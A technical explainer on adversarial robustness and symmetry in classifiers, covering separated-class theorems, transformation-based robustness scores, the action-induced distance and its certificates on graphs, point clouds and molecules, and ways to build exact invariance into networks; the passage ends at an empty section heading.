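Suppose any two data points with different true labels are more than 2ε apart. Then the classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is accurate and robust with radius ε at every data point.

If a data point x with true label y moves by at most ε to x′, then x′ is at most ε from class y. By the triangle inequality, x′ is more than 2ε − ε = ε from any other class, so class y is still the nearest.

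Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues prove this result using a score for each class, equal to the distance to that class divided by r. They call data r-separated if different classes are at least 2r apart. A data point's own class then has score 0 and every other class has a score of at least 2. Moving the point by r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can overtake its own. (At a distance of exactly 2r a midpoint can tie, which is why the version above asks for more than 2ε.)

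They then measured the separation in four image collections, using the max norm. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. The table gives the smallest distance from a training or test image to a training image of another class.

| Collection | Twice the usual ε | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test images |
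|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance between images of different classes is more than 2ε, except for a few duplicated or very noisy images. In SVHN, the exceptions were three images out of 73,257. Even the larger ε = 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST meets the condition, since 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 is below the MNIST distance of 0.737. In the max norm, the condition only requires two images of different classes to differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel.

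These measurements cover finite samples, while the theorem concerns every input that can occur. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that close pairs of images from different classes must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. The result therefore shows that high robust accuracy is possible on these test sets, but does not guarantee it on all future images.

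The theorem also leaves open how to find the robust classifier. An accurate classifier may be fragile even when the classes are far apart. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) gives an artificial example in which one class contains images of vertical stripes and the other horizontal stripes. Every pixel is brighter by a tiny amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by overall brightness, but changing every pixel by slightly more than a reverses its answer. A classifier that used the direction of the stripes would tolerate far larger changes.

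Learning a robust classifier can also take more informative data than learning an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* considers two classes just far enough apart for a linear classifier to be robust with radius r. Any line between the classes is accurate, but only one is robust at that radius, and finding it requires examples close to the facing edges of both classes.

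For neural networks, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that the most robust training methods they tried had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also describes the difficulty as one of learning robust classifiers that generalise to new data, and emphasises the amount of training data.

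### Small transformation sets that do not overlap

For rotations and shifts, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml avoid the chains in another way. Their transformation sets, the parts of the orbits that occur in the data, do not overlap. Let G(x) be the set that contains x. The worst-case loss becomes

L_rob(f) = E max ℓ(f(x′), Y), with the maximum over all x′ in G(X),

and the ordinary loss is L_nat(f) = E ℓ(f(X), Y). They prove two theorems about these losses.

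**Theorem 1.** If the network can represent every function that is constant on each set, then every function that minimises the worst-case loss is constant on each set. Minimising the ordinary loss among functions that are constant on each set also minimises the worst-case loss.

The proof removes unnecessary variation in f. Suppose f gives two different outputs a and b on one set. For each label, the worst-case loss is the larger of the losses of a and b. Using only the output with the lower average loss never increases the worst-case loss, and strictly decreases it if a and b have different losses for some label that occurs. The second statement follows because a function that is constant on each set has the same loss with or without the maximum.

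**Theorem 2.** Suppose the label has the same distribution at every image in a set. Then every function that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss. If, in addition, every image in each set can occur and different outputs have different losses, every function that minimises the ordinary loss is constant on each set.

For the first part, the best output at one image in a set is also the best at the others, because the labels have the same distribution. So some function f* that is constant on each set has the lowest possible ordinary loss. Let g be any minimiser of the worst-case loss. Each image belongs to its own set, so the worst case is never better than the ordinary case, and

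L_nat(g) ≤ L_rob(g) ≤ L_rob(f*) = L_nat(f*).

Therefore g also has the lowest possible ordinary loss. Robustness does not reduce accuracy here because a classifier can be ideal without distinguishing images within a set.

The condition on labels is essential. Suppose one set contains a 6 and the 9 produced by rotating it 180°, and both are equally frequent. A classifier that labels both correctly makes no ordinary errors, but its worst-case error is 100%, because each image's set contains the other image. A classifier that always outputs 6 has 50% error by both measures, so lowering the worst-case error in this case reduces accuracy.

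Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml take one set from each orbit, but their proofs require only that the sets do not overlap. One could therefore put the nearly upright 6s in one set and the 9s in another, even if they share an orbit. However, someone has to know where to divide the orbit, because the group does not determine where.

The theorems also assume unlimited data and an exact minimiser. In practice, nobody knows which set a photograph belongs to or where in the set it lies. If a set covers angles from −15° to 15°, a search has to try turns of up to 30° in both directions to cover the set from either edge. From a photograph at 15°, that search reaches 45°, well outside the set. Training therefore uses overlapping search ranges and minimises an upper bound on L_rob. The approach still worked well in the experiments, and it raised ordinary accuracy on house numbers.

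### Why norm balls break the assumption

The balls around data points generally overlap without being equal, so an input can belong to more than one. Both proofs fail here because replacing f by a constant on one ball also changes it on part of any ball that overlaps it.

For example, suppose the data are 0 with label A and 0.15 with label B, equally frequent, and ε = 0.1. Neither point lies in the ball around the other, so the true label is constant on the data in each ball. But both balls contain the interval from 0.05 to 0.1, and no classifier can give those inputs both labels, so the best possible robust accuracy is 50%. A classifier that always outputs A achieves this, but its ordinary accuracy is also only 50%. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.075 has an ordinary accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of zero. The conclusion of Theorem 2, that minimising the worst-case error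 also gives the lowest ordinary error, therefore does not hold here.

This conflict disappears if the classes are more than 2ε apart, because the ε-balls around points in one class then do not intersect those around points in another. The unions of balls for each class are therefore disjoint, so they are the orbits of some group, but constructing that group requires the true label of every data point.

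### The smallest transformation that changes the label

One can measure how far an input can move before its label changes, instead of fixing a limit such as 30° in advance. Fawzi and colleagues give a definition that covers both pixel changes and groups. Let T_r(x) be the input x after a perturbation r. The robustness of f at x is the size of the smallest r for which f(T_r(x)) ≠ f(x). For pixel changes, T_r(x) = x + r, and f is constant on B(x, ε) exactly when its robustness at x exceeds ε.

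For geometric transformations, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, use the score

Δ(x; f) = min d(e, g) / ‖x‖, with the minimum over all g in G for which f(g·x) ≠ f(x).

Here e is the identity, and d measures how far the transformation g is from it. Pixels and degrees have no common unit, so this distance is measured by how much g changes the image's appearance.

The Euclidean distance between the original and the transformed image is a poor choice for d. In a long row of dark pixels with one bright pixel of value 1, moving the bright pixel by one place gives an image at distance √2 from the original, and so does moving it by ten places. Fawzi and Frossard instead measure the length of the shortest path through the transformed images. If the bright pixel moves one place at a time, the path length is √2 for the one-place shift and 10√2 for the ten-place shift.

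Manitest lays a grid over the possible transformations, with steps of half a pixel for shifts and 9° for rotations. It visits the grid points in order of their distance from the identity, runs the classifier on each transformed image, and stops when the label first changes. The method works for any classifier, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of parameters that describe a transformation. Fawzi and Frossard used it to show that two classifiers with similar accuracy can have different invariance scores.

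*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaced the grid with a faster search called ManiFool. At each step, ManiFool uses the network's gradient to find the small transformation that most reduces the current label's lead, applies it, and repeats until the label changes. On MNIST, with shifts, rotations and scaling combined, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image with an average score of 1.26, while Manitest took 29.5 seconds with an average score of 1.25. For shifts alone, the two took about the same time, but ManiFool's score was 1.68 and Manitest's was 1.54, so ManiFool can miss the smallest transformation.

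ManiFool made it possible to test networks trained on ImageNet. Kanbak and colleagues found that small and sometimes imperceptible transformations changed the labels these networks assigned. Within each family of networks, those with more layers had higher scores. Kanbak and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network for one extra pass on images that ManiFool had transformed, which raised its score from 1.13 to 1.78. Training on randomly transformed images raised it to 1.55.

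These scores start from individual images, so they do not require the label to stay the same along a chain of small transformations. A classifier that is exactly invariant under the whole group has no finite score, because no transformation in the group changes its label. A higher score is not always better, because a good digit classifier should change its label before a 6 has turned through 180°.

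### Stability to deformations

The other graded approach limits the change in the network's output to an amount that grows with the size of the transformation. It comes from work on smooth warps, which stretch and bend an image. A warp replaces the image x(u) by x(u − τ(u)), where τ(u) is the displacement at position u. If τ is constant, the warp is a shift.

Smooth warps with smooth inverses form a group, but invariance under the whole group is too strong. A warp can bend the stroke of a 1 into a 2, a 3 or a 7, so an invariant classifier would give all four digits the same label. Restricting the group to small warps doesn't work because small deformations compose into large ones, as *Geometric Deep Learning* points out. Invariance under shifts alone is too weak, according to *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2013), because most of the variation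 in images lies outside such a small group.

The compromise is to choose a group G for exact invariance, such as the shifts, and a cost c(τ) that measures how far a warp is from G. Stability to deformations requires

‖f(τ·x) − f(x)‖ ≤ C c(τ) ‖x‖,

where f now gives scores or other numerical features, τ·x is the warped image and C is a constant. For shifts, c(τ) can be the largest rate at which the displacement varies from place to place. It is zero for a shift and small for a gentle warp. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) gives the example of a galaxy whose image is slightly warped by gravitational lensing but still shows the same galaxy.

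This condition does not force the two ends of a chain to agree, because if each of ten warps can change the output by a small amount, all ten together can change it by roughly ten times as much. The condition still guarantees that an image keeps its label if its highest score leads the next by more than twice the bound, since each score moves by at most the bound.

Exact invariance under shifts does not imply stability under small deformations. The Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of waves, and the sizes of those waves do not change when the signal shifts. But squeezing a signal by 1% raises a frequency of 10 to about 10.1 and a frequency of 1,000 to about 1,010. If the signal is a long-lasting wave at the higher frequency, the squeeze moves it to a different place in the list of sizes, and the change can be as large as the signal itself. *Geometric Deep Learning* states that this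 can happen however small the deformation is.

Wavelets, which are short wave packets of different widths, avoid the problem. Each packet responds to a band of frequencies, and the band is wider at high frequencies, so squeezing the signal slightly leaves most of the response in the same band. *Geometric Deep Learning* cites a 2012 result by Stéphane Mallat that wavelet outputs move with a deformed signal, up to an error proportional to the size of the deformation. The outputs are equivariant rather than invariant, so later steps have to merge their values over larger and larger regions, much as pooling layers do in image networks.

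*Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (2017) proves bounds of this kind for a mathematical model of convolutional networks. One term depends on how unevenly the warp moves the image, and another depends on how far it moves the image. The second term shrinks as the last pooling layer covers a larger region, and the size of that region typically grows exponentially with the number of layers.

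One can measure a trained network's stability directly. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) divides the average squared change in a network's output under smooth warps by the average squared change under random noise. A ratio well below 1 means the network is much less sensitive to warps than to noise. The warps can't be arbitrarily small, because the result for a displacement much smaller than a pixel depends mostly on the interpolation method.

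Before training, the ratio was about 1 for the leading image networks tested, so their design alone did not make them relatively stable. They became relatively stable during training, but only when the training set was large. In a fully connected network, which has no convolutional layers, the ratio rose during training instead.

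## Measuring distance up to a symmetry

Some tasks need both kinds of robustness. A program that recognises a chair from a list of scanned points should ignore the order of the list, which is an exact symmetry, and also the scanner's small measurement errors, which are not a symmetry. Schuchardt and colleagues combined the two in one definition. They keep the norm ball, but measure the distance between two inputs after applying the transformation in the group that brings them closest together.

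### Three requirements, one distance

Let d be an ordinary distance between inputs, such as the Euclidean distance, and let G be the symmetry group of the task. A group element can move an input a long way in d without changing what the input shows. A norm ball large enough to contain every transformed copy also contains inputs with other true labels. For example, a Euclidean ball around (1, 0, 0, 0) needs a radius of √2 to reach the other three shifts, and that ball also contains the blank signal (0, 0, 0, 0).

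Schuchardt and colleagues therefore look for a new distance d̂ that meets three requirements for all inputs x and x′:

- d̂(x, g·x′) = d̂(x, x′) for every g in G, so transforming x′ costs nothing.
- d̂(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x′), so inputs that were close stay close.
- d̂ is the largest function that meets the other two requirements. Without this condition, a distance of zero between all inputs would qualify.

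Exactly one function meets all three:

d̂(x, x′) = min d(x, g·x′), with the minimum over all g in G.

To prove this, take any function d̂ that meets the first two requirements. Then d̂(x, x′) = d̂(x, g·x′) ≤ d(x, g·x′) for every g, so d̂(x, x′) is at most the minimum of d(x, g·x′) over g. The minimum also meets both requirements. Replacing x′ by h·x′ changes each g·x′ into gh·x′, but gh runs through the whole group as g does, so the minimum stays the same. It is at most d(x, x′) because g can be the identity. The minimum is therefore the largest such function.

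The Euclidean distance between x = (1, 0, 0, 0) and x′ = (0, 0, 0.9, 0) is √(1² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.35. Cyclically shifting x′ by one or three places moves its bright pixel to the fourth or second position and leaves the distance unchanged. Shifting it by two places gives (0.9, 0, 0, 0), which is 0.1 away from x, so d̂(x, x′) = 0.1 under cyclic shifts.

Schuchardt and colleagues call d̂ the action-induced distance. Their contribution is the argument that robustness should be measured with it, and they do not claim to have invented it. Mathematicians call it the quotient metric. In *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory*, Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2026) study how well Euclidean distances can reproduce it.

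The name "metric" is justified if the group preserves d, meaning that d(g·x, g·x′) = d(x, x′). Shifts, rotations and reorderings all preserve the Euclidean distance. In that case d̂ is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, since

d(x, gh·z) ≤ d(x, g·y) + d(g·y, gh·z) = d(x, g·y) + d(y, h·z),

and one can choose g and h to make both terms on the right as small as possible.

Multiplying every pixel by a positive number does not preserve distances. If we could transform both inputs, we could bring any two images arbitrarily close together by darkening both. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that transforming both inputs can make the distance smaller than necessary, which violates the third requirement.

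### A ball around every point of the orbit

The new perturbation set of x contains all inputs x′ with d̂(x, x′) ≤ ε. Because every group element has an inverse, this is the same set as

{g·x′ : g in G, d(x, x′) ≤ ε}.

The set contains every point reached by making a small change to x and then applying any transformation in the group. For x = (1, 0, 0, 0) and ε = 0.1, it consists of four balls, one around each shift of x, and contains both (0.95, 0.05, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0).

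These sets still don't divide the inputs into separate classes, because alignment doesn't lengthen any step in a chain of small changes. The new requirement, too, must therefore apply only at chosen data points, not at every input.

The result about separated classes carries over, because its proof needs only the triangle inequality. If classes are more than 2ε apart in d̂, the classifier that picks the nearest class in d̂ is accurate and robust at every data point. But the separation has to be measured again in d̂, because passing from inputs to orbits never increases a distance and can reduce one sharply, as *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* (2025) notes. Suppose (1, 0, 0, 0) has label A and (0, 0, 0.9, 0) has label B. At ε = 0.1, their Euclidean distance of 1.35 is more than enough for a classifier to be correct and robust in the ordinary sense at both signals. Their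 aligned distance is only 0.1, so no classifier can be both correct and robust in the new sense at both. The distances that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured between image classes therefore do not show whether the classes remain separate after alignment.

### When the output should move as well

A label should stay the same when the input moves, but other kinds of output should move with it. Schuchardt and colleagues give the example of predicting a person's path from drone footage. If the drone rotates, the predicted path should rotate with the image, even when the camera is noisy. Directly comparing the paths predicted before and after the rotation would make a perfect predictor look fragile.

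Their correction is to undo the transformation on the output before comparing. Let d_out be a distance between outputs. A prediction f(x) is robust with input tolerance ε and output tolerance δ if

d_out(f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′)) ≤ δ for every g in G and every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The neighbour sum h from the four-pixel example shows the effect. Start with (1, 0, 0, 0), dim it to (0.9, 0, 0, 0) and shift it by two places. The outputs before and after are

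h(1, 0, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1) and h(0, 0, 0.9, 0) = (0, 0.9, 0.9, 0),

which are about 1.90 apart. Undoing the shift turns the second output into (0.9, 0, 0, 0.9), about 0.14 from the first. Only the dimming is left.

The input distance uses whichever group element aligns the inputs best, but aligning the outputs the same way would be wrong. A model that rotated its predicted path by a random angle would then look as good as one that rotated it correctly. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) makes the same correction by applying the inverse group element to a model's output scores, and notes that this reduces the equivariant case to the invariant one.

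For classifiers, the group leaves the labels alone, so g⁻¹ has no effect. With δ = 0, the condition becomes f(g·x′) = f(x).

This definition has two familiar special cases. If G contains only the identity, it is ordinary robustness on a norm ball. If ε = 0, the only allowed change is a group element, and δ bounds the equivariance error, which measures how far f(g·x) is from g·f(x). Measuring this error requires the correct group action on the output. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) tested a measure called LEE that assumes a particular output action. Among the point-cloud networks compared, one that is exactly rotation-equivariant by construction ranked last under LEE, and an untrained one ranked first.

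### Why a model with the right symmetry needs only an ordinary certificate

If the model f shares the task's symmetry, then for every g and x′

g⁻¹·f(g·x′) = g⁻¹·g·f(x′) = f(x′).

If a model has the task's symmetry, the group element drops out of the condition, which becomes d_out(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ for every x′ in the norm ball. Such a model is therefore robust in the new sense exactly when it is robust in the ordinary sense.

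A certificate for one norm ball therefore covers all its transformed copies. For a classifier on MNIST images that is invariant to wrap-around shifts, it covers the balls around up to 784 shifted images. Schuchardt and Günnemann proved in 2022 that if an invariant point-cloud classifier is constant on a ball, it is also constant on the ball's transformed copies. Under the 2023 definition, this is desirable because the task itself makes the copies equivalent.

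If a model lacks the symmetry, an ordinary certificate does not guarantee that it passes the new test. The earlier linear score x₁ + 1.1x₂ + 0.9x₃ + x₄ − 0.5 gives (0, 0.5, 0, 0) and its shift (0, 0, 0.5, 0) different labels, so it fails the new test at the first signal even with ε = 0. Yet that signal has an ordinary certificate at radius 0.02, because its score is 0.05 and a change of Euclidean length 0.02 alters the score by at most about 0.04.

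Attacks carry over without this assumption. Every group contains the identity, so any ordinary adversarial example is also a failure under the new definition, whatever symmetry the model has.

### Graphs and edit distance

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. A computer usually stores it as a table of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j are joined. The numbering of the N nodes is arbitrary, so the symmetry group consists of all N! renumberings.

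The chain 1–2–3–4 has edges 12, 23 and 34. Renumbering it as 2–4–1–3 replaces them with 24, 14 and 13. Every off-diagonal entry in the table changes, but the graph is the same. If d counts changed edges, then d = 6 and d̂ = 0. Here d̂ is the graph edit distance, the fewest edges one must insert or delete to turn one graph into a renumbered copy of the other.

Deciding whether the graph edit distance is below a given limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all graphs. But robustness to graph edit distance can be certified without computing the distance. Graph neural networks usually give the same output however the nodes are numbered, so an existing certificate for d changed table entries is also a certificate for graph edit distance.

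Schuchardt and colleagues also extended existing certificates to let users set different costs for insertions and deletions. They tested this on Citeseer, a network of 3,327 nodes, each with a list of 0/1 attributes and one of six labels to predict. At an edit distance of 25, the certified accuracy (the share of predictions that are correct and provably robust) was 6.6% when adding an attribute cost 1, and 23.4% when it cost 4. Some increase is inevitable because fewer insertions fit within the same distance. However, raising the cost of deletions had no noticeable effect, which suggests that the classifier is vulnerable mainly to insertions. On PROTEINS, where each whole graph gets one label, raising the cost of deleting edges improved certified accuracy more than raising the cost of inserting them.

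The strength of these guarantees also depends on the proof method. On Cora-ML, another network with labelled nodes, one method certified attribute changes up to an edit distance of 10, and another certified them beyond 50.

### Point clouds and registration distance

A point cloud with N points in three dimensions is an N × 3 table of coordinates. If the group contains all reorderings, rotations and translations, d̂ is the registration distance, the distance that remains after the best matching of points and the best rigid motion.

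Suppose one cloud has points at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and another has points at (5, 5) and (5, 6.1). Comparing the coordinates directly gives a distance of about 10.2. The points in the first cloud are 1 apart and those in the second are 1.1 apart, so after a quarter turn and a translation that aligns the midpoints, each point is off by 0.05. The registration distance is therefore about 0.07.

How hard d̂ is to compute depends on the group. If the inputs are lists of numbers and the group contains all reorderings, sorting both lists gives the best alignment. The lists (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.9) become (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), which are 0.1 apart. Cahill and colleagues describe sorting as an invariant map that reproduces d̂ exactly. Most groups have no such map. For quarter turns of the plane, even the best invariant map into a Euclidean space stretches some distances about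 1.53 times as much as others.

Schuchardt and colleagues tested point-cloud classification on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 classes. Each object is a cloud of 1,024 points scaled to fit in a sphere of radius 1, and the test set has 2,468 objects. They treated only reordering of the points as a symmetry. They used two networks that ignore the order of points, PointNet and DGCNN, and applied randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over a network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Gaussian noise of equal strength on every coordinate preserves the symmetry, so the certificates hold for the distance between two clouds after their points are matched as closely as possible.

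With noise of standard deviation 0.2, both networks were more than 80% accurate, and DGCNN had clearly stronger guarantees. The noise level sets a trade-off, because more noise allows larger certified distances but lowers accuracy:

| Standard deviation of the noise | PointNet accuracy | DGCNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% | 90.4% |
| 0.25 | 75.5% | 79.9% |

Across the noise levels tested, the certificates reached distances of up to 0.8. At that distance, all 1,024 points can each move 0.025 and also be reordered in any of more than 10²⁶³⁹ ways. 3DVerifier, a method designed for PointNet, had earlier certified an average distance of 0.959 without considering reorderings. PointNet ignores the order of its points, so that result also holds after any reordering.

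### Forces in molecules

The MD17 dataset contains many spatial configurations of eight molecules, and the task is to predict the force on each atom. Rotating a molecule should rotate the forces with it, and shifting it without rotation should leave them unchanged. Schuchardt and colleagues trained DimeNet++, a network with these symmetries, on 1,000 configurations of each molecule and evaluated the guarantees on 1,000 others. They smoothed the predictions with noise of one femtometre.

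The average test error ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å across molecules. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres (an atom is roughly 100,000 femtometres across), the average guaranteed bound on the change in the predicted forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the test error. Schuchardt and colleagues present the guarantee mainly as protection against errors in measurement or in earlier steps of a simulation, rather than against an attacker. With ten and a hundred times as much noise, the certified distances and the bounds on the output both grew roughly in proportion.

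Two other networks with the right symmetry showed that a more accurate network can have weaker robustness guarantees. SphereNet had lower test errors than SchNet (0.45 to 1.4, against 0.51 to 1.89), but its average bounds were weaker (0.35 to 1.61, against 0.04 to 0.12). Sharing the task's symmetry extends a guarantee to transformed inputs, but the guarantee at the original input can still be weak.

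### Full groups, parts of groups, and no group

Many studies test a single family of transformations, such as small rotations, without adding noise. They require d_out(f(x), f(t·x)) ≤ δ for every t in the family. Schuchardt and colleagues relate this requirement to their definition in three cases.

If the family of transformations is a full group, such as the cyclic shifts, the requirement is the special case of the new definition where ε = 0 and the group acts trivially on the outputs.

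If the family is only part of a group, such as rotations of up to 10°, the same formula applies with g limited to that part. This is weaker than requiring it for the whole group. However, the aligned distance d̂ can't be restricted in this way. If every input is at distance zero from its rotations by up to 10°, it is also at distance zero from repeated rotations, so d̂ doesn't distinguish a 6 from a 9. A graded condition avoids this. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) calls a function group-Lipschitz if it is stable to transformations close to the identity, and distinguishes this from invariance.

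If the family has no group structure, as with rotations that involve interpolation, one can choose a distance for which the inputs within ε of x are exactly its transformed versions. The requirement then becomes ordinary robustness with the trivial group. Such a distance always exists, because one can set every transformed version at distance ε and everything else at distance 2ε. This construction explains little, because it only restates which changes are allowed and provides no symmetry for extending a certificate beyond them.

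### Limits of the definition

Applying the definition requires knowing the group. If the group for a digit task wrongly includes a 180-degree rotation, a classifier that tells 6 from 9 counts as fragile. Schuchardt and colleagues also list symmetries that do not fit the framework, such as those that can apply a different transformation at each position.

Extending ordinary certificates also requires a model with the task's exact symmetry. Such models are standard for graphs and molecules, but some of the best image models, such as vision transformers, lack this symmetry. Networks designed to be rotation-equivariant can also fail to be exactly so, because rotating a pixel image involves interpolation. In 2023, Schuchardt and colleagues left certificates for such "almost equivariant" models to future work.

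Such a certificate would need two bounds. Suppose f(x′) is within δ of f(x) for every x′ in the norm ball, and undoing g on f(g·x′) gives an output within η of f(x′). By the triangle inequality, the corrected output is then within δ + η of f(x). The bound η has to hold for every g and every x′ in the ball, so measuring the equivariance error only at the data points is not enough.

Some research on symmetry and adversarial examples does not use the combined definition. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to image networks but defined robustness on a plain norm ball. Their preferred design runs ordinary convolutional layers alongside the equivariant ones and merges the results. Because the ordinary layers are not rotation-equivariant, the merged network generally isn't either, so a guarantee for an upright image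 may not hold when the image is rotated.

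## Building exact invariance into a network

An ordinary certificate extends to every transformed copy of an input only if the network is exactly invariant, and training alone usually does not make it so. Engineers can guarantee exact invariance by averaging the network's output over the group, replacing its layers with group convolutions, or moving every input to a standard pose before the network processes it.

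### Averaging over the group

Take any network f that outputs scores, and a finite group G with |G| elements. Define

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x), with the sum over all g in G.

A network f can be made invariant under a finite group G by averaging its scores over all transformed copies of the input, which gives F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_{g∈G} f(g·x). For any h in G, replacing x with h·x only reorders the terms of the sum, because gh runs through the whole group as g does, so F(h·x) = F(x). The classifier picks the label with the highest averaged score. For a continuous group, such as all rotations, an integral replaces the sum.

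Averaging the earlier linear score x₁ + 1.1x₂ + 0.9x₃ + x₄ − 0.5 over the four cyclic shifts gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 0.5. A nonlinear f can retain more than the sum of the pixels. For example, the product x₁x₂ averages to (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₁)/4, which is 1/4 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 for (1, 0, 1, 0).

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) point out in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that averaging over the group leaves an already invariant function unchanged, and that if f is continuous, so is the averaged function F. The drawback is that averaging requires one network evaluation per group element.

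Averaging over a random sample of the group takes less computation, but the invariance is no longer exact, and for a huge group the averaging may help very little. Dym and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron on MNIST digits converted to clouds of 100 points in random order. The network's accuracy was 22.6% with averaging over 25 random reorderings at test time and 25.5% without averaging.

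### Group convolution and pooling

An ordinary convolution slides a small filter over an image and computes a dot product at each position. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended this from shifts to other transformations, such as turning the filter. For an image x and a filter ψ, their layer computes

(x ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ x(u) ψ(g⁻¹u), with the sum over all pixel positions u.

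This is the dot product of the image with the filter transformed by g. The output has one value per group element.

For example, number the pixels of a 2 × 2 image clockwise from the top left. A clockwise quarter turn moves each value to the next position, so it acts exactly like the cyclic shift s. Let the filter be (2, 1, 0, 0) and the image (1, 1, 0, 0), whose top row is bright. The four turned filters are

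(2, 1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 2, 1), (1, 0, 0, 2),

and their dot products with the image are 3, 2, 0, 1. After a quarter turn the image is (0, 1, 1, 0), and the dot products are 1, 3, 2, 0. These are the same values, one place further on, so their maximum is 3 both times. The diagonal image (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 2, 1, 2, 1, with maximum 2. The pooled value therefore ignores turns but still separates the two patterns.

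The general proof starts with the dot product of the image transformed by h and the filter transformed by g. Undoing h on both only reorders the terms of the sum, so the result equals the dot product of the original image and the filter transformed by h⁻¹g. Transforming the image therefore only permutes the outputs across the group, so their maximum or sum over the whole group is invariant.

In later layers, both the inputs and the filters are functions on the group, and the same proof applies. Applying a nonlinear function to each value separately preserves equivariance. A deep network can therefore stay equivariant until its last layers and pool only there.

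Cohen and Welling used randomly rotated MNIST digits to test whether a network should pool over rotations after every layer or only at the end. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 5.03%. A network built for shifts and quarter turns had an error rate of 3.21% when it pooled over the turns after every layer, and 2.28% when it pooled only at the end. Cohen and Welling had expected early pooling to do worse because it discards the relative orientations of a digit's parts.

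### Moving each input to a standard pose

Canonicalization uses a rule c that picks one member of each orbit as the standard pose, so c(x) lies in the orbit of x and c(g·x) = c(x) for every g. The classifier F(x) = f(c(x)) is then invariant for any f, since F(g·x) = f(c(g·x)) = f(c(x)) = F(x).

For four-pixel signals, the canonicalization map c can return the cyclic shift that comes last in dictionary order, which sends (0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0.2). It can sort a list of numbers whose order is arbitrary, or subtract the mean position from a point cloud whose location is arbitrary. The network then runs only once per input.

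### The cost as the group grows

| Group | Elements | Averaging | Group convolution | Standard pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | 4 | 4 evaluations | 4 copies of each filter | 1 evaluation |
| Quarter turns and mirror images | 8 | 8 evaluations | 8 copies of each filter | 1 evaluation |
| Cyclic shifts of a 28 × 28 image | 784 | 784 evaluations | an ordinary convolution | 1 evaluation |
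| Reorderings of n points | n! | n! evaluations | n! values per filter | 1 evaluation after sorting |

Copying the filters takes almost no time, but applying the copies adds computation. A network for shifts and quarter turns with as many parameters as an ordinary one needs about four times as many multiplications in each layer after the first. Cohen and Welling's method also requires listing the group's elements, which rules out continuous groups and very large ones.

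Finding the pose also takes time. *Lexican* (Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for point clouds that handles rotations and reorderings together. Its worst-case running time grows as n² log n for n points, and it took 1.3 milliseconds on a cloud of 2,048 points.

Exact invariance can take less computation than the size of the group suggests. DeepSets applies a function φ to each of n points and feeds the sum φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ) to further layers. The sum does not depend on the order of the points, so n evaluations of φ give exact invariance under all n! reorderings. This design relies on the special structure of reorderings.

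Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, asked whether something similar holds for any group. They studied regression in which the learned function is a weighted sum of r fixed features. Invariance under one group element is then a set of linear equations in the r weights. A 2025 method for finite groups imposed these equations only for a set of elements that generates the group. Every finite group G has a generating set of at most log₂|G| elements, so 21 are enough for the reorderings of ten points.

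An infinite group may have no finite generating set, so the 2026 algorithm draws group elements at random. It keeps an element only if its equations exclude some function that the earlier equations allowed. Each element it keeps lowers the dimension of the allowed space by at least one, so it keeps at most r elements, however large the group is. For example, with linear scores on four pixels, drawing s² first forces w₁ = w₃ and w₂ = w₄, which leaves two free weights. Drawing s later forces all four weights to be equal, and no further shift adds a constraint.

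The result is exactly invariant with high probability, and the running time is polynomial in the number of samples and the dimension of the data. The algorithm must sample uniformly from the group, which can be hard. It also relies on fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its own. The theorem therefore shows that exact invariance does not inherently require heavy computation, but it does not provide an efficient construction for deep networks.

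### Why a standard pose can jump

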